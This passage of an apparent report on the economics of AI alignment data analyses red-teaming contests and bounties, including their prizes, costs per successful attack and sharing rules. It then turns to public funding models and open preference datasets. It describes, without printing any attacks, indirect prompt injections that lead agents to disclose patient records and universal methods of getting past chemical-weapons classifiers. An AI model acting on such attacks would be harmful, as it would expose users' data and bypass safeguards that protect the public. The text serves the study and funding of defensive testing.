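Licensing can also make a new dataset cheaper to produce. The invented tenancy-law set of 30,000 demonstrations cost €3 million but earned only €1 million during its lead time. If a housing charity licensed 30,000 stored letters for €5 each, and lawyers charged €20 a letter to remove personal details and add a marking rule, the set would cost €750,000. Its maker could recover that before a copier arrived, even without a property right. The letters would still cover only the problems that tenants brought to the charity, so the maker would need to commission new work on mistakes that chatbots make and human advisers don't.

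## Red-teaming competitions and bounties

People who look for chatbots' mistakes often work without a contract. A developer or a government offers prizes for making a model misbehave, and testers who fail get nothing. Paying by result suits this work better than it suits preference labelling, because a sponsor can usually tell whether an attack worked. For example, if an AI agent at a clinic must not open other patients' files, a program can check whether it opened one.

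Red-teaming data also loses value quickly with repetition, because the developer can start work on a repair after the first report of a flaw and may learn nothing from the tenth. Reports can also do harm, since anyone who reads a working attack can try it. Sponsors therefore care who finds a flaw first and who hears about it afterwards.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which a program verified the harmful action in 39 of 41 scenarios, while the other two relied on an AI judge alone. When the researchers later reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again, but many did not. An attack that passes an automatic check may therefore exploit a flaw that appears only some of the time.

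### Three contests and a larger successor

Gray Swan, an American AI security company, ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in March and April 2025. The Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind put up $171,800. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to do 44 forbidden things, such as disclosing a patient's records or selling insulin above the legal price. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

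The sponsoring laboratories received the full set of attacks (Gray Swan, 2025). Gray Swan sells defences against such attacks but promised entrants that it would not train those defences on their work. The organisers also turned 4,700 of the attacks into a benchmark, which they planned to keep private.

Anthropic's test in February 2025 was much narrower. The company invited the public to get past its classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, on eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work in a week. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a "universal" method, meaning a single method that worked on all of them. Four entrants got past all eight, one of them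 with a universal method. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total, including $25,000 to two who qualified for neither prize, and used the findings to improve its classifiers.

OpenAI offered the most money, $500,000, in an August 2025 competition to find flaws in gpt-oss-20b, a model anyone can download and run. The competition was held on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries. Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025) reports that ten winning teams were to receive $50,000 each and that the judges came from OpenAI and other laboratories. An event listing, TheJoAI's *Red‑Teaming Challenge*, states that each team could report up to five flaws and had to upload its findings to Kaggle as datasets.

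Gray Swan held another contest in late 2025, described by Dziemian and colleagues, which offered $40,000 for indirect prompt injections, attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads while it works. Its successor, IPI Black, offered $300,000 from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and the developer Reflection AI (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). New scenarios appeared weekly until 2 November 2026. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes IPI Black as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind, although OpenAI's Kaggle prize fund was bigger.

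### What a finding costs

Dividing the prize money by attempts and by successes gives very different prices.

| Contest | Prizes | Attempts | Successes | Per attempt | Per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan and UK institute, 2025 | $171,800 | 1.8 million | 62,000 | 10 cents | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan, late 2025 | $40,000 | 271,588 | 8,648 | 15 cents | $4.63 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $55,000 | 300,000 | 4 | 18 cents | $13,750 |

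An attempt cost 10 to 18 cents in each contest. The price of a success varied because the contests defined success differently. Gray Swan counted any single forbidden action by any model, while Anthropic's four successes each required getting past all eight questions. If only the universal method counts as a success, Anthropic paid $55,000 for one.

The Kaggle contest gives only a rough range for the cost per flaw. If all 600 entries had each contained five genuine flaws, with no duplicates, OpenAI would have paid about $170 per flaw. If only the ten winning entries were useful, they contained at most 50 flaws, and OpenAI paid at least $10,000 per flaw.

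The price of a successful attack also depends on the model. Dziemian and colleagues found that 8.5% of attempts succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. At 15 cents an attempt, a successful attack cost under $2 on Gemini and about $30 on Claude.

Anthropic's prizes came to about $15 an hour for the 3,700 hours entrants worked, while Surge pays $25 to $50 an hour for general commissioned work. At $50 an hour, the same time would have cost $185,000. If Gray Swan's entrants in spring 2025 spent about 44 seconds on each attempt, as Anthropic's did, they worked about 22,000 hours for less than $8 an hour.

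The sponsors' full costs also include building the simulated workplaces, running the models and judging appeals. An hour of contest work also isn't equivalent to an hour of a vendor's work, because a contest admits beginners whom a vendor would screen out. Even so, the sponsors got a lot of work for little money.

### Paying for the first success or for every success

Suppose a tester has 20 hours. Finding one flaw that nobody has reported takes all 20. Rewording a known attack takes 15 minutes, and every version that works counts as a success.

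| Payment rule | Earned by searching | Earned by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| $600 to the first person to report each flaw | $600 | $0 |
| $10 for every success | $10 | $800 |

With ten such testers, the sponsor would pay up to $6,000 under the first rule and learn of up to ten new flaws. Under the second, it would pay $8,000 and get 800 records of flaws it already knew about.

Paying only the first finder makes the work riskier. If there is an even chance that someone else reports the same flaw first, the search pays $300 on average, or $15 an hour. The sponsor may then have to double the prize to keep people searching.

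Near-duplicates have some value, because a model trained on one wording of an attack may still fail to resist another. But a sponsor can produce them more cheaply with AI. Anthropic trained the classifiers in its 2025 test largely on examples that it generated and varied with Claude, so human testers are most useful for finding attacks that AI would not have generated.

Real contests mix the rules. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, half the $171,800 went to leaderboards for the most successes. Another $45,000 was shared equally among successes, so each earned $5 if a round had 3,000 of them and $1 if it had 15,000. Only $25,800 went to people who were first, in $300 bounties for breaking a model on every target in a round. There was also $10,000 for finding harmless requests that models wrongly refused, which discourages developers from making models safer at the expense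 of usefulness.

Gray Swan tried to limit repetition by crediting each tester only once for each combination of model and target, but many testers could still be credited for the same combination. With 22 models and 44 targets, there were at most 968 combinations, so testers broke each one about 64 times on average. The five leaders each broke 924. Counting each combination once raises the price from $2.77 to at least $177. That still isn't quite the price of a flaw, because one weakness can open many combinations and two attacks on the same combination can exploit different weaknesses.

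The rule also let a tester reuse one attack on other models and targets. In the late 2025 contest, Dziemian and colleagues found a group of 63 nearly identical successful attacks, all from one person. They had removed only exact copies aimed at the same model and target, so changing one word would have been enough to avoid removal.

Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a different scoring rule. Teams shared $10,000 for solving as many levels as they could, with bonus points for solving levels early and for solving levels that few other teams solved. The second bonus rewards rare findings without making the whole score depend on speed.

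When a contest has a fixed list of targets, judges can assess entries quickly, but entrants find only the kinds of failure the sponsor listed. Entrants in the Kaggle contest had to submit flaws nobody had identified before, so a panel of experts had to decide which were new and serious. Neither design guarantees that testers will look for failures that would embarrass the sponsor. For example, a laboratory can leave off the list whether its companion chatbot keeps lonely people up at night if it doesn't want to know.

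### Why people compete for so little

Gray Swan paid 161 people in the spring 2025 contest, about 8% of those who took part. The top ten received $53,700 in total, nearly a third of the money. Anyone who had earned less than $100 had to carry the balance over to a later contest.

Leaderboards draw this effort partly because a high rank is worth more than the cash. The top ten in 2025 got fast-tracked job interviews at Gray Swan and the UK institute. Gray Swan (2025) reported in its announcement of a weekly training contest that it had hired more than ten contractors from among its entrants by June 2025. The company therefore also uses contests to recruit, though an entrant ranked 200th mostly gets unpaid practice.

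Contests also find talent that an employer might miss. Kahn reports that the best performer in Gray Swan's original arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. A programme that requires relevant experience might never have found this person.

This supply of cheap work may not last. Attacking AI agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots did, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The company's online community has stayed at about 15,000, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep members interested. If volunteers lose interest, sponsors will have to pay closer to a professional wage.

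Rewards for the hardest findings are already rising. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal method of defeating the model's biological safeguards. In July, OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and private and doubled the reward. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the company's top reward for conventional security flaws has risen even higher, to nearly $172,000. That is about as much as Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest paid all its winners combined.

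A bounty can also produce useful evidence even if nobody is paid. Before its public test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal method of defeating an earlier version of its classifiers. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours looking for such a method, and none found one. Anthropic learned something about the strength of its defence, though the testers did most of the work and received no payment.

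### Paying twice for the same flaw

Models from different companies often share weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues tried attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest model to break in their contest, on the other models. Between 44% and 81% worked, depending on the model. Attacks that beat the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The attacks that are most expensive to find are therefore the ones that other laboratories would most like to see.

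Under that contest's rules, each laboratory received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Only the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, received all the attacks. OpenAI would therefore have to pay again to discover that an attack found on Claude also works on GPT. In the spring 2025 contest, every sponsoring laboratory had received the full set.

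Private bounties share less. OpenAI's biological bounty puts all prompts and findings under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic's similar scheme, which pays up to $35,000, also requires one, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A tester who found that one method defeats both companies' models would probably need one company's permission to warn the other.

Laboratories have reasons for this secrecy besides safety. Seven of the 22 models in the spring 2025 contest stayed anonymous in the published ranking at their developers' request, which spared those developers some embarrassment.

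### Shared reporting, and the risk of arming attackers

One remedy is a clearing house for flaws, similar to the systems software companies use for security bugs. A tester would file one standard report giving the model and version, what the model did, how serious the result was and how to reproduce it. The clearing house would try the attack on other models and alert every developer whose model failed. The British institute would be a natural host because it already holds full records from at least one contest.

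Sharing would create a free-rider problem, because a laboratory that expects to receive its rivals' findings has less reason to offer bounties itself. A common fund would deal with this if it gave the reports only to members and, for free, to small developers who could not afford to join. IPI Black already pools money from four developers, so the remaining step is to share the resulting reports.

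Critics object that sharing reports helps attackers, and the risk grows with the number of recipients. If each organisation has a 2% chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak is about 10% with five recipients and about 64% with fifty. A developer can patch ordinary software and tell users to update, but training a weakness out of a model may take months. The developer also can't repair copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

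Keeping attacks secret protects less than this suggests, though. Fewer than 2,000 people, many of them amateurs, found 62,000 successful attacks in a month, so a determined criminal could probably find some too. A developer that never hears about an attack remains exposed to it, even if the attack is kept secret.

Dziemian and colleagues chose a compromise. They published the simulated environments from their contest, so outsiders can test their own attacks, and offered to run their benchmark of 2,679 attacks for others on request. The only attacks they released were 95 on the open-weight model Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. Microsoft went further with the contest described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) and published its records as an open dataset. That helps university researchers and small developers but makes the attacks less useful as a test.

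There is a strong case for sharing working attacks among affected developers and a government institute, because each extra recipient can repair something. The case for publishing the attacks is weaker, at least until developers have had time to respond, but the public could still get a description of each failure and a list of the models that had it.

### Protecting testers whom nobody invited

Contest entrants have permission to attack a model, but outside researchers often do not, because companies' terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards. Even researchers who mean to report the flaws they find could lose the accounts they need for their work or face a lawsuit.

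Under a proposed safe harbour, developers would promise not to ban or sue testers who follow set rules. The rules might require testers to avoid other people's data, stop once the flaw is clear and report it before publishing. Developers worry that a criminal caught attacking a model would claim to be a researcher. Requiring testers to register beforehand would make that harder, but developers would have to be barred from turning away critics. One company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies, so full protection would need legislation.

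In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems that don't count as security vulnerabilities. Under a bounty, the company still decides which problems it will pay for. A safe harbour would also protect a university team that wanted to study the companion chatbot, but the team would have to find its own funding.

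## Public funding: the human genome, Landsat and alignment grants

A university team that wanted to study a companion chatbot might apply for a government grant. Governments can pay for data that no company has reason to buy and then give it to everyone. Researchers can use two older cases, the human genome and Landsat satellite imagery, to measure what cheap, open access to costly data adds.

### Two groups sequence the same genes

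The Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort to sequence human DNA, or work out the order of its chemical units, began in 1990. From 1996 its laboratories followed the "Bermuda rules" and posted each new sequence online within 24 hours. A private company, Celera, formed in 1998 to do the same job in three years. Celera published a draft in 2001 and stopped. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

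For up to two years, some genes were available only from Celera, which protected them by contract. Anyone could look at the data after agreeing not to redistribute it or use it commercially. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and universities and other non-profit institutions paid $7,500 to $15,000 per laboratory. Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially also had to negotiate a licence. The customers knew that the same genes would soon be free, so Celera was in effect selling earlier access. Its founder, Craig Venter, said the customers "didn't want to wait for it".

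In *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, Williams (2013) asked whether this period of restricted access reduced later research and products. The simplest comparison is between 1,682 Celera genes and 2,851 genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Public genes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers per gene since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
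| Genes with a suspected or established link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of Celera's contracts. The public project had prioritized genes of known medical importance, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. Williams therefore adjusted for the number of papers about each gene between 1970 and 2000 and put the remaining loss at roughly 20 to 30%. The individual estimates range more widely, with losses of about 12 to 15% for papers, 22 to 23% for diagnostic tests and 28 to 35% for links to traits.

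A second comparison followed each gene over time, which controls for fixed differences in how promising the genes were. Publications rose in the first year after Celera's control of a gene ended and stayed higher. While Celera controlled a gene, scientists published about 0.11 fewer papers on it each year, a large drop given that the average gene had 0.24.

The third comparison used only Celera's own genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003. Earlier publications did not predict which genes the project released first, so the order was probably close to random.

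### Why two years of contracts had a lasting effect

Publications on each group of genes rose in the year it became free, and the two groups then had similar numbers of papers. But several years later, the genes released in 2003 still had fewer known links to traits.

Discoveries accumulate, so a group of genes released late does not catch up if scientists put equal effort into each group. Suppose they find new links for 2% of the genes in a group each year once the group is free. A group released a year late stays two percentage points behind one released on time until scientists work faster on the late group, and they had no particular reason to do so. Williams' results are consistent with scientists losing a full year of research for each extra year of restriction and never making it up.

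Licences should have prevented much of this, since Celera and a drug company with a good idea could both profit from a deal. Williams suggests several reasons deals failed. Celera seems to have negotiated most licences after the other side had made its discovery. By then, the other side had spent its research money and was in a weak position to bargain. A company that approached Celera before making its discovery had to reveal its idea to a firm that also developed products. Academics had free access for non-commercial work, but one told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

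Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have studied other genes instead, in which case the loss to research as a whole was smaller than 20 to 30%. The study also doesn't test whether the world would have been better off without Celera. After the company formed, the public project moved its completion date up from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited Celera with the faster pace. The prospect of selling exclusive access may therefore have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome, including the genes that Celera then restricted.

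A government could have paid Celera a lump sum for its rights and released the gene sequences at once, rewarding the company without restricting use of the sequences. Williams mentions this option, known as a buyout. A buyout could also work for an AI laboratory's old red-teaming records, though the laboratory would know much better than the government what they were worth.

### Satellite images and gold

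NASA launched the first Landsat satellite in 1972 to photograph the Earth's land, mainly for agriculture. The programme had cost about $125 million by then. The American government sold the images to anyone, without intellectual property restrictions, for about $10 to $50 each. The US Geological Survey made the archive free in 2008, and use rose sharply.

Gold often lies along faults, the long fractures in the Earth's crust, and geologists found unmapped faults in Landsat images. But some regions waited years longer than others for a usable image, because clouds spoiled many attempts and the satellites' tape recorders wore out. Full coverage took 9,493 images, each of an area 185 kilometres square.

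Nagaraj (2022) used these accidents as a natural experiment in *The Private Impact of Public Data*. Mining companies had no influence over clouds or tape recorders, so the delays should have had little to do with where gold prospects were improving. Nagaraj compared the change in discoveries in regions that had received an image with the change in regions still waiting for one. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows for some regions containing more gold than others. Researchers lacked the data to apply it to Europe's database right.

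Landsat nearly doubled the rate of significant gold discoveries after a region had been mapped, and the share made by new entrants rose from about 10% to 25%. An earlier version, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj 2015), found that discoveries by small exploration firms rose 5.8-fold and those by established companies 1.7-fold. If small firms had made 10 of every 100 discoveries before, they would now make 58 and established companies 153. The small firms' share would then be 27%, close to the published 25%.

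Small firms probably gained more because large ones could already afford their own aerial surveys. Other obstacles remained, though. The effect was almost three times as strong where local rules favoured mining, and where institutions were weak, the images helped established companies but not small firms.

The doubling comes from comparing mapped regions with unmapped ones. Some of the increase may have come from companies moving their exploration from unmapped regions to mapped ones, so the doubling may overstate how much extra gold they found worldwide.

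### Choosing the data and paying for enough of it

Both cases are good evidence that people reuse data more when access is cheap and unrestricted, but much weaker evidence that governments know what data to buy. Landsat's planners were thinking of crops, and its usefulness for finding gold was a lucky extra. This supports open access, since nobody has to foresee every use, but it doesn't show that a committee could have picked the most useful dataset in advance. Both datasets also turned out to be valuable, and economists have less reason to study a public dataset that nobody used.

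Governments funding the genome project and Landsat also had a clearer idea of what to collect. The genome and the Earth's surface are finite, and a correct gene sequence from 2001 is still correct. Nobody can list every way a chatbot might go wrong, and an attack that works on today's model may be useless against next year's. A government buying alignment data would therefore have to decide more often what to collect, and act faster.

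Public budgets can also fall short. *Raw Knowledge*, Maurer's paper for a 1999 workshop of the US National Research Council, describes the Table of Isotopes, a large database of nuclear measurements. The Department of Energy spent about $800,000 a year on the group in Berkeley that produced it, yet the table was on average five years behind the scientific literature. A commercial publisher also sold the table as a book and CD-ROM. To stay ahead of copiers, the publisher required the group to supply new material every year, along with extra graphics and software. The group would otherwise have spent more of its effort updating the data.

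### Free to download but risky to combine

Data that a government has paid for can still carry legal restrictions. European biologists rely on shared databases of genes, proteins and diseases, many of which universities run on public grants. The database right can cover these databases automatically, because curators invest heavily in gathering and checking other people's results. A university may not want to stop anyone from using its database, but users can't be sure unless the university has said so.

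This matters most when a database becomes outdated. Some older biological databases offer no way for software to query them and keep no clear record of past versions. The cheapest way to build a better one is to start from a copy of the old one's contents, but the database right lets the owner forbid that. If a dozen institutions contributed, it may be unclear who owns the right and could give permission.

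The EU's 2019 Open Data Directive deals with part of the problem. Public bodies may not use the database right to block re-use of the data the directive covers, which includes publicly funded research data once researchers have made it public through a repository or in a similar way. But the directive exempts data in which others hold rights, and some personal data. The text-and-data-mining exception doesn't solve all of the remaining problem, because it doesn't let a research institute publish the contents of a database it has copied for analysis.

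If universities in five countries each collected tenants' opinions of chatbot answers with a private partner that kept its rights, a sixth university could analyse all five sets for its own research, but it might need five permissions to publish a combined set. Some of the sets may carry no database right, because the European court distinguishes between obtaining data and creating it, but a cautious university lawyer would probably still ask for all five permissions.

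Critics of the database right argue that it serves no purpose for publicly funded data, because the public has already paid for the work. But owners of an open collection can use their rights to enforce its rules, such as a share-alike licence, which lets people reuse the data only if they release what they build on the same terms. Either way, a government can cheaply avoid most of the uncertainty by making every grant conditional on a standard licence that covers both copyright and the database right.

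### What governments spend on alignment

The UK's AI Security Institute funds alignment research through a grant programme called the Alignment Project. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reports that it launched in July 2025 with £15 million, or about $20 million. The total reached £27 million in February 2026, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 466 institutions in 42 countries sent more than 800 applications, of which 60 succeeded. If the whole £27 million went to those 60, the average grant was £450,000.

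Some of this money is private. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, several charities, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. The announcements don't give the taxpayers' share. Amazon's cloud business also offered £5 million in computing credits, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

Another British public body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has a larger programme called Safeguarded AI, with a budget of about £59 million. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include experts in formal verification, the practice of proving mathematically that a system meets its specification.

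The AI Security Institute's other programmes are smaller. Its Challenge Fund has £5 million for research on AI security, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The institute's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 from the fund. An earlier scheme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in all, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. In 2024 Canada set aside C$50 million over five years for all the work of its own AI Safety Institute. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million for research on safe learning systems, with help from private philanthropy.

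Governments spend much more on broader security than on alignment. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* describes an October 2026 British plan that gives £70 million to one centre for finding software vulnerabilities, more than twice the Alignment Project's total.

None of these funders publishes how much it spends on datasets. The Alignment Project probably spends only a small share of its money on them. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (AI Security Institute, 2025) lists papers, code, simulations, experiments, services and prototypes as acceptable results, but not datasets, although applicants can claim the cost of licensing existing datasets. The three projects the Institute chose to illustrate its first round are an AI system that checks its own hypotheses, an economic theory of incentives for AI, and a more predictable method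 of training. None of the three is mainly about making a dataset, though the researchers may well produce useful data.

A tenth of the £27 million would pay for roughly one dataset at €3 million, the cost of the invented scam red-teaming records. Mercor took in about £27 million every eleven days in the first half of 2026.

The grant terms are also looser than the Bermuda rules. The recipient owns any intellectual property it develops, and funders decide on publication case by case. The funders get a free licence that they can pass on to others, so the Institute could in principle make a dataset widely available. But the terms don't require anyone to release the data, let alone within 24 hours.

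### Grants and direct orders

A grant suits a problem that the government does not understand well enough to specify, because researchers propose what to study and a panel picks the best proposals. Grants are less suited to producing data. Academics build careers on papers, so a team has little reason to spend its last six months cleaning records for other people. The Alignment Project also normally pays monthly in arrears, so a small tenants' charity, unlike a university, might struggle to pay 500 raters before the first payment arrives.

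With direct commissioning, a public agency writes the specification itself and orders the data from a vendor or university, as laboratories do. The contract can require immediate release under an open licence. But the agency would have to compete with laboratories for experts and would need staff who can tell a good specification from a bad one.

Mandatory release needs an exception for test data. The agency could keep those records private, let approved auditors use them, and publish them when it retires the test.

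Under both arrangements the public pays even if the data turns out to be poor. Contests reduce that risk, and the British institute has co-sponsored one, but an entrant can't count on winning enough to pay for a large project. A purchase commitment is a middle option in which the government promises in advance to pay a fixed price for every item that meets a published standard, up to a maximum.

### A promise to buy

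In the best-known example, five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion in 2009 to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. Manufacturers agreed to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the fund raised the price to $7 for about a fifth of the doses, which helped pay for new factories. The vaccines had to meet a published specification, and the World Bank backed the donors' pledges.

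Pfizer and GSK, the first suppliers, had developed their vaccines before they signed up, so the scheme is better evidence that a promise can expand production than that it can lead to an invention. That is encouraging for alignment data, because people already know how to make most of it and only need someone to pay for it.

In the invented scam red-teaming example, a government wants 24,000 records of distinct, working attempts to make chatbots write scam messages. The maker must spend €900,000 on recruiting testers and building a simulated inbox, then €70 on each record. It expects 80% of its records to pass, so it must make 30,000, for a total cost of €3 million. The price it needs depends on when the records become free, because it can sell them privately until then.

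| When the records become free | Private sales | Needed from the government | Per accepted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | €0 | €3.0 million | €125 |
| After two years | €0.2 million | €2.8 million | €117 |
| Never | €1.5 million | €1.5 million | €62.50 |

Keeping the records private permanently halves the public cost, but small developers who can't afford them wouldn't have access. A two-year delay saves only 7%, and by then many of the attacks will be out of date. Given the experience with Celera's genes, immediate release looks like better value.

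The government therefore promises €130 for each accepted record, up to €3.12 million. If 80% pass, the maker makes a profit of €120,000. If only 60% pass, the government pays €2.34 million for 18,000 records and the maker loses €660,000. Under a €3 million grant, the public would have borne that loss. A maker that fears a poor result will want a higher price in return for taking on this risk.

Competition can also make the scheme fail. If two makers each supply half the records, each still has to spend €900,000 on its own set-up, so each spends €1.95 million in total and receives €1.56 million. A maker that expects this may never start. The vaccine fund avoided the problem by having manufacturers sign up for shares of the total in advance, and a government buying data could do the same.

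The scheme's success depends on the standard for acceptance. As in the red-teaming contests, paying for every attack that works would encourage people to submit rewordings of the same attack, so the government would need to rerun each attack on several models and reject near-duplicates. Preference data fits the scheme badly because a maker could collect the full price for careless work.

The promise must also be binding. In February 2026 the British government said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The AI Security Institute now says in *The Alignment Project* that it is "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". Applicants lost little more than the time they spent preparing, but a company that had spent €900,000 expecting sales would have lost much more, and other companies would be less likely to trust a later promise.

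### Slow procurement

The Alignment Project opened for applications on 30 July 2025 and announced its first grants on 20 February 2026, almost seven months later. Laboratories can order data from a vendor in far less time, and may release several new models in seven months. The delay is a serious objection to using grants to fund data on attacks against a particular model.

Delay matters less for a housing lawyer's worked answers, which stay useful until the law changes. An agency could also sign general contracts with several vendors and then place small orders at short notice. A purchase commitment removes another source of delay, because makers can start without waiting for a panel to approve each project. But the agency still has to agree first on the standard the data must meet, and revise it as models change.

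### Whose preferences count

Governments have political interests, and preference data affects how a model answers. A ministry could choose raters who prefer cautious answers about protests or flattering ones about its policies. Even an honest ministry has to decide whether a dataset about letters to tenants should include more tenants or more landlords.

Private buyers make the same decisions with less scrutiny, and they have reason to favour paying customers. Public data has the advantage that outsiders can inspect these decisions if the agency publishes how it recruited raters and what each group preferred. A national statistics office could draw the sample so that ministers don't pick the people, and developers could then weight the groups differently. This would not stop a government determined to produce propaganda, which is a good reason for several governments and independent funders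 to pay for preference data.

Attack records raise this problem less sharply, since hardly anyone wants a chatbot that helps to rob pensioners.

Company funding has its own political problem, because a company could turn down research it doesn't welcome. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria. There is no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic has used this to reject unwelcome research. But a team that wants to study whether these companies' chatbots keep lonely people awake would be wise to look for a funder that doesn't sell chatbots.

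### Rivals who use the data for free

Taxpayers may object to paying for data that rich companies and foreign competitors can use for free, but the objection is weak for safety data. A pensioner loses the same savings whichever company's chatbot wrote the scam message, so the public gains when a Chinese laboratory trains on the data too. However, publishing attacks that still work may help criminals, so some records should go to developers before they are made public.

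The objection has more force for data that mainly makes models more capable. A public set of coding demonstrations would help a foreign competitor as much as a domestic one, and the laboratories would probably have paid for similar data anyway. If they respond to a €3 million public dataset by cutting €2 million from their own orders, the public has bought only €1 million of extra data. Governments get the most for their money by funding what laboratories spend least on, such as data on the opinions of people who never use the model, tests for independent auditors, and data on harms that would be expensive for a company to fix.

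## Open preference datasets: OpenAssistant, PRISM and Arena

Like governments, volunteers, universities and companies can provide free alignment data, and they have released preference datasets that anyone can download. Contributors have worked for points on a leaderboard, an hourly wage or free use of AI models, and the reward has affected who took part and what they produced.

### OpenAssistant's volunteers

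In 2023 OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write and rate the kind of conversations that laboratories buy. Its organisers thought a few laboratories dominated alignment research because only those laboratories had good human feedback, and they wanted to open the field up. Volunteers played both the user and the assistant, then ranked the assistants' replies (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, *OpenAssistant Conversations*, 2023). More than 13,500 people completed over 625,000 tasks, producing 161,443 messages in 35 languages. The organisers released the messages under a licence that allows commercial use.

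OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points for each task, and more if others rated their work highly. Writing opening questions was so popular that the organisers held a lottery to choose which ones to continue. When the data was released, 52,159 of the 66,497 conversations contained only an opening question, and only 10,968 were complete. OpenAssistant could not move people to the tasks that needed doing, as an employer could have, and could only offer more points for them.

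The contributors differed greatly from the general public. In a survey of 270 of them, 89.1% were male and the median age was 26. Spanish was the second most common language because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community had promoted the project. A few very active contributors wrote a large share of the data.

One model trained on the data scored above ChatGPT in a chatbot ranking, but none of the models scored more than 0.20 on a programming test where ChatGPT scored 0.72. The models they were built on were also weaker than ChatGPT, so the data was not the only reason for the gap.

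OpenAssistant has since closed. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 paper (Wang et al.) places it in a first generation of open preference data that suffered from simple prompts and limited quality control. Later in 2023, datasets such as UltraFeedback used GPT-4 instead of human raters. NVIDIA went back to human raters but, unlike OpenAssistant, paid them.

### PRISM's paid participants

PRISM, an academic project led from Oxford, examined whose preferences such datasets record. Most earlier datasets gave little or no information about their raters. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour. Each person completed a survey about their background and values, then held about six conversations with AI models, some of them on subjects that people in their community disagree about. In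 each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer.

PRISM contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and each conversation is linked to an anonymised profile of the participant. The team published the participants' words under a licence that requires only attribution, but restricted the models' replies to non-commercial use.

Participants spent an average of 70 minutes on the work, so their pay totalled about £15,750, excluding recruitment fees and researchers' salaries. The average Alignment Project grant would cover that pay 28 times. At the same rate per person, a charity could pay a thousand tenants for a total of £10,500.

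PRISM collected its data in English only, during one month in late 2023. The sample leaned towards white, Western and educated people. About 16% of participants had never knowingly used a language model, which is unusual for preference data. Even these participants rated answers to their own questions, so the data doesn't show how people judge letters sent to them by someone else's chatbot.

### Community Alignment and the missing answers

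Meta's researchers have since found another limitation of PRISM, which a larger sample would not fix. Raters can only choose among the answers they see. Some people who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would want a secular one. If all four replies are secular, even a deeply religious rater has to choose one of them.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how common this problem is. They measured values on two standard scales, one running from traditional to secular and the other from valuing security to valuing self-expression. People in every country varied widely, but all 21 models tested leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers in English. The models' answers matched only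 41% of people's preferences.

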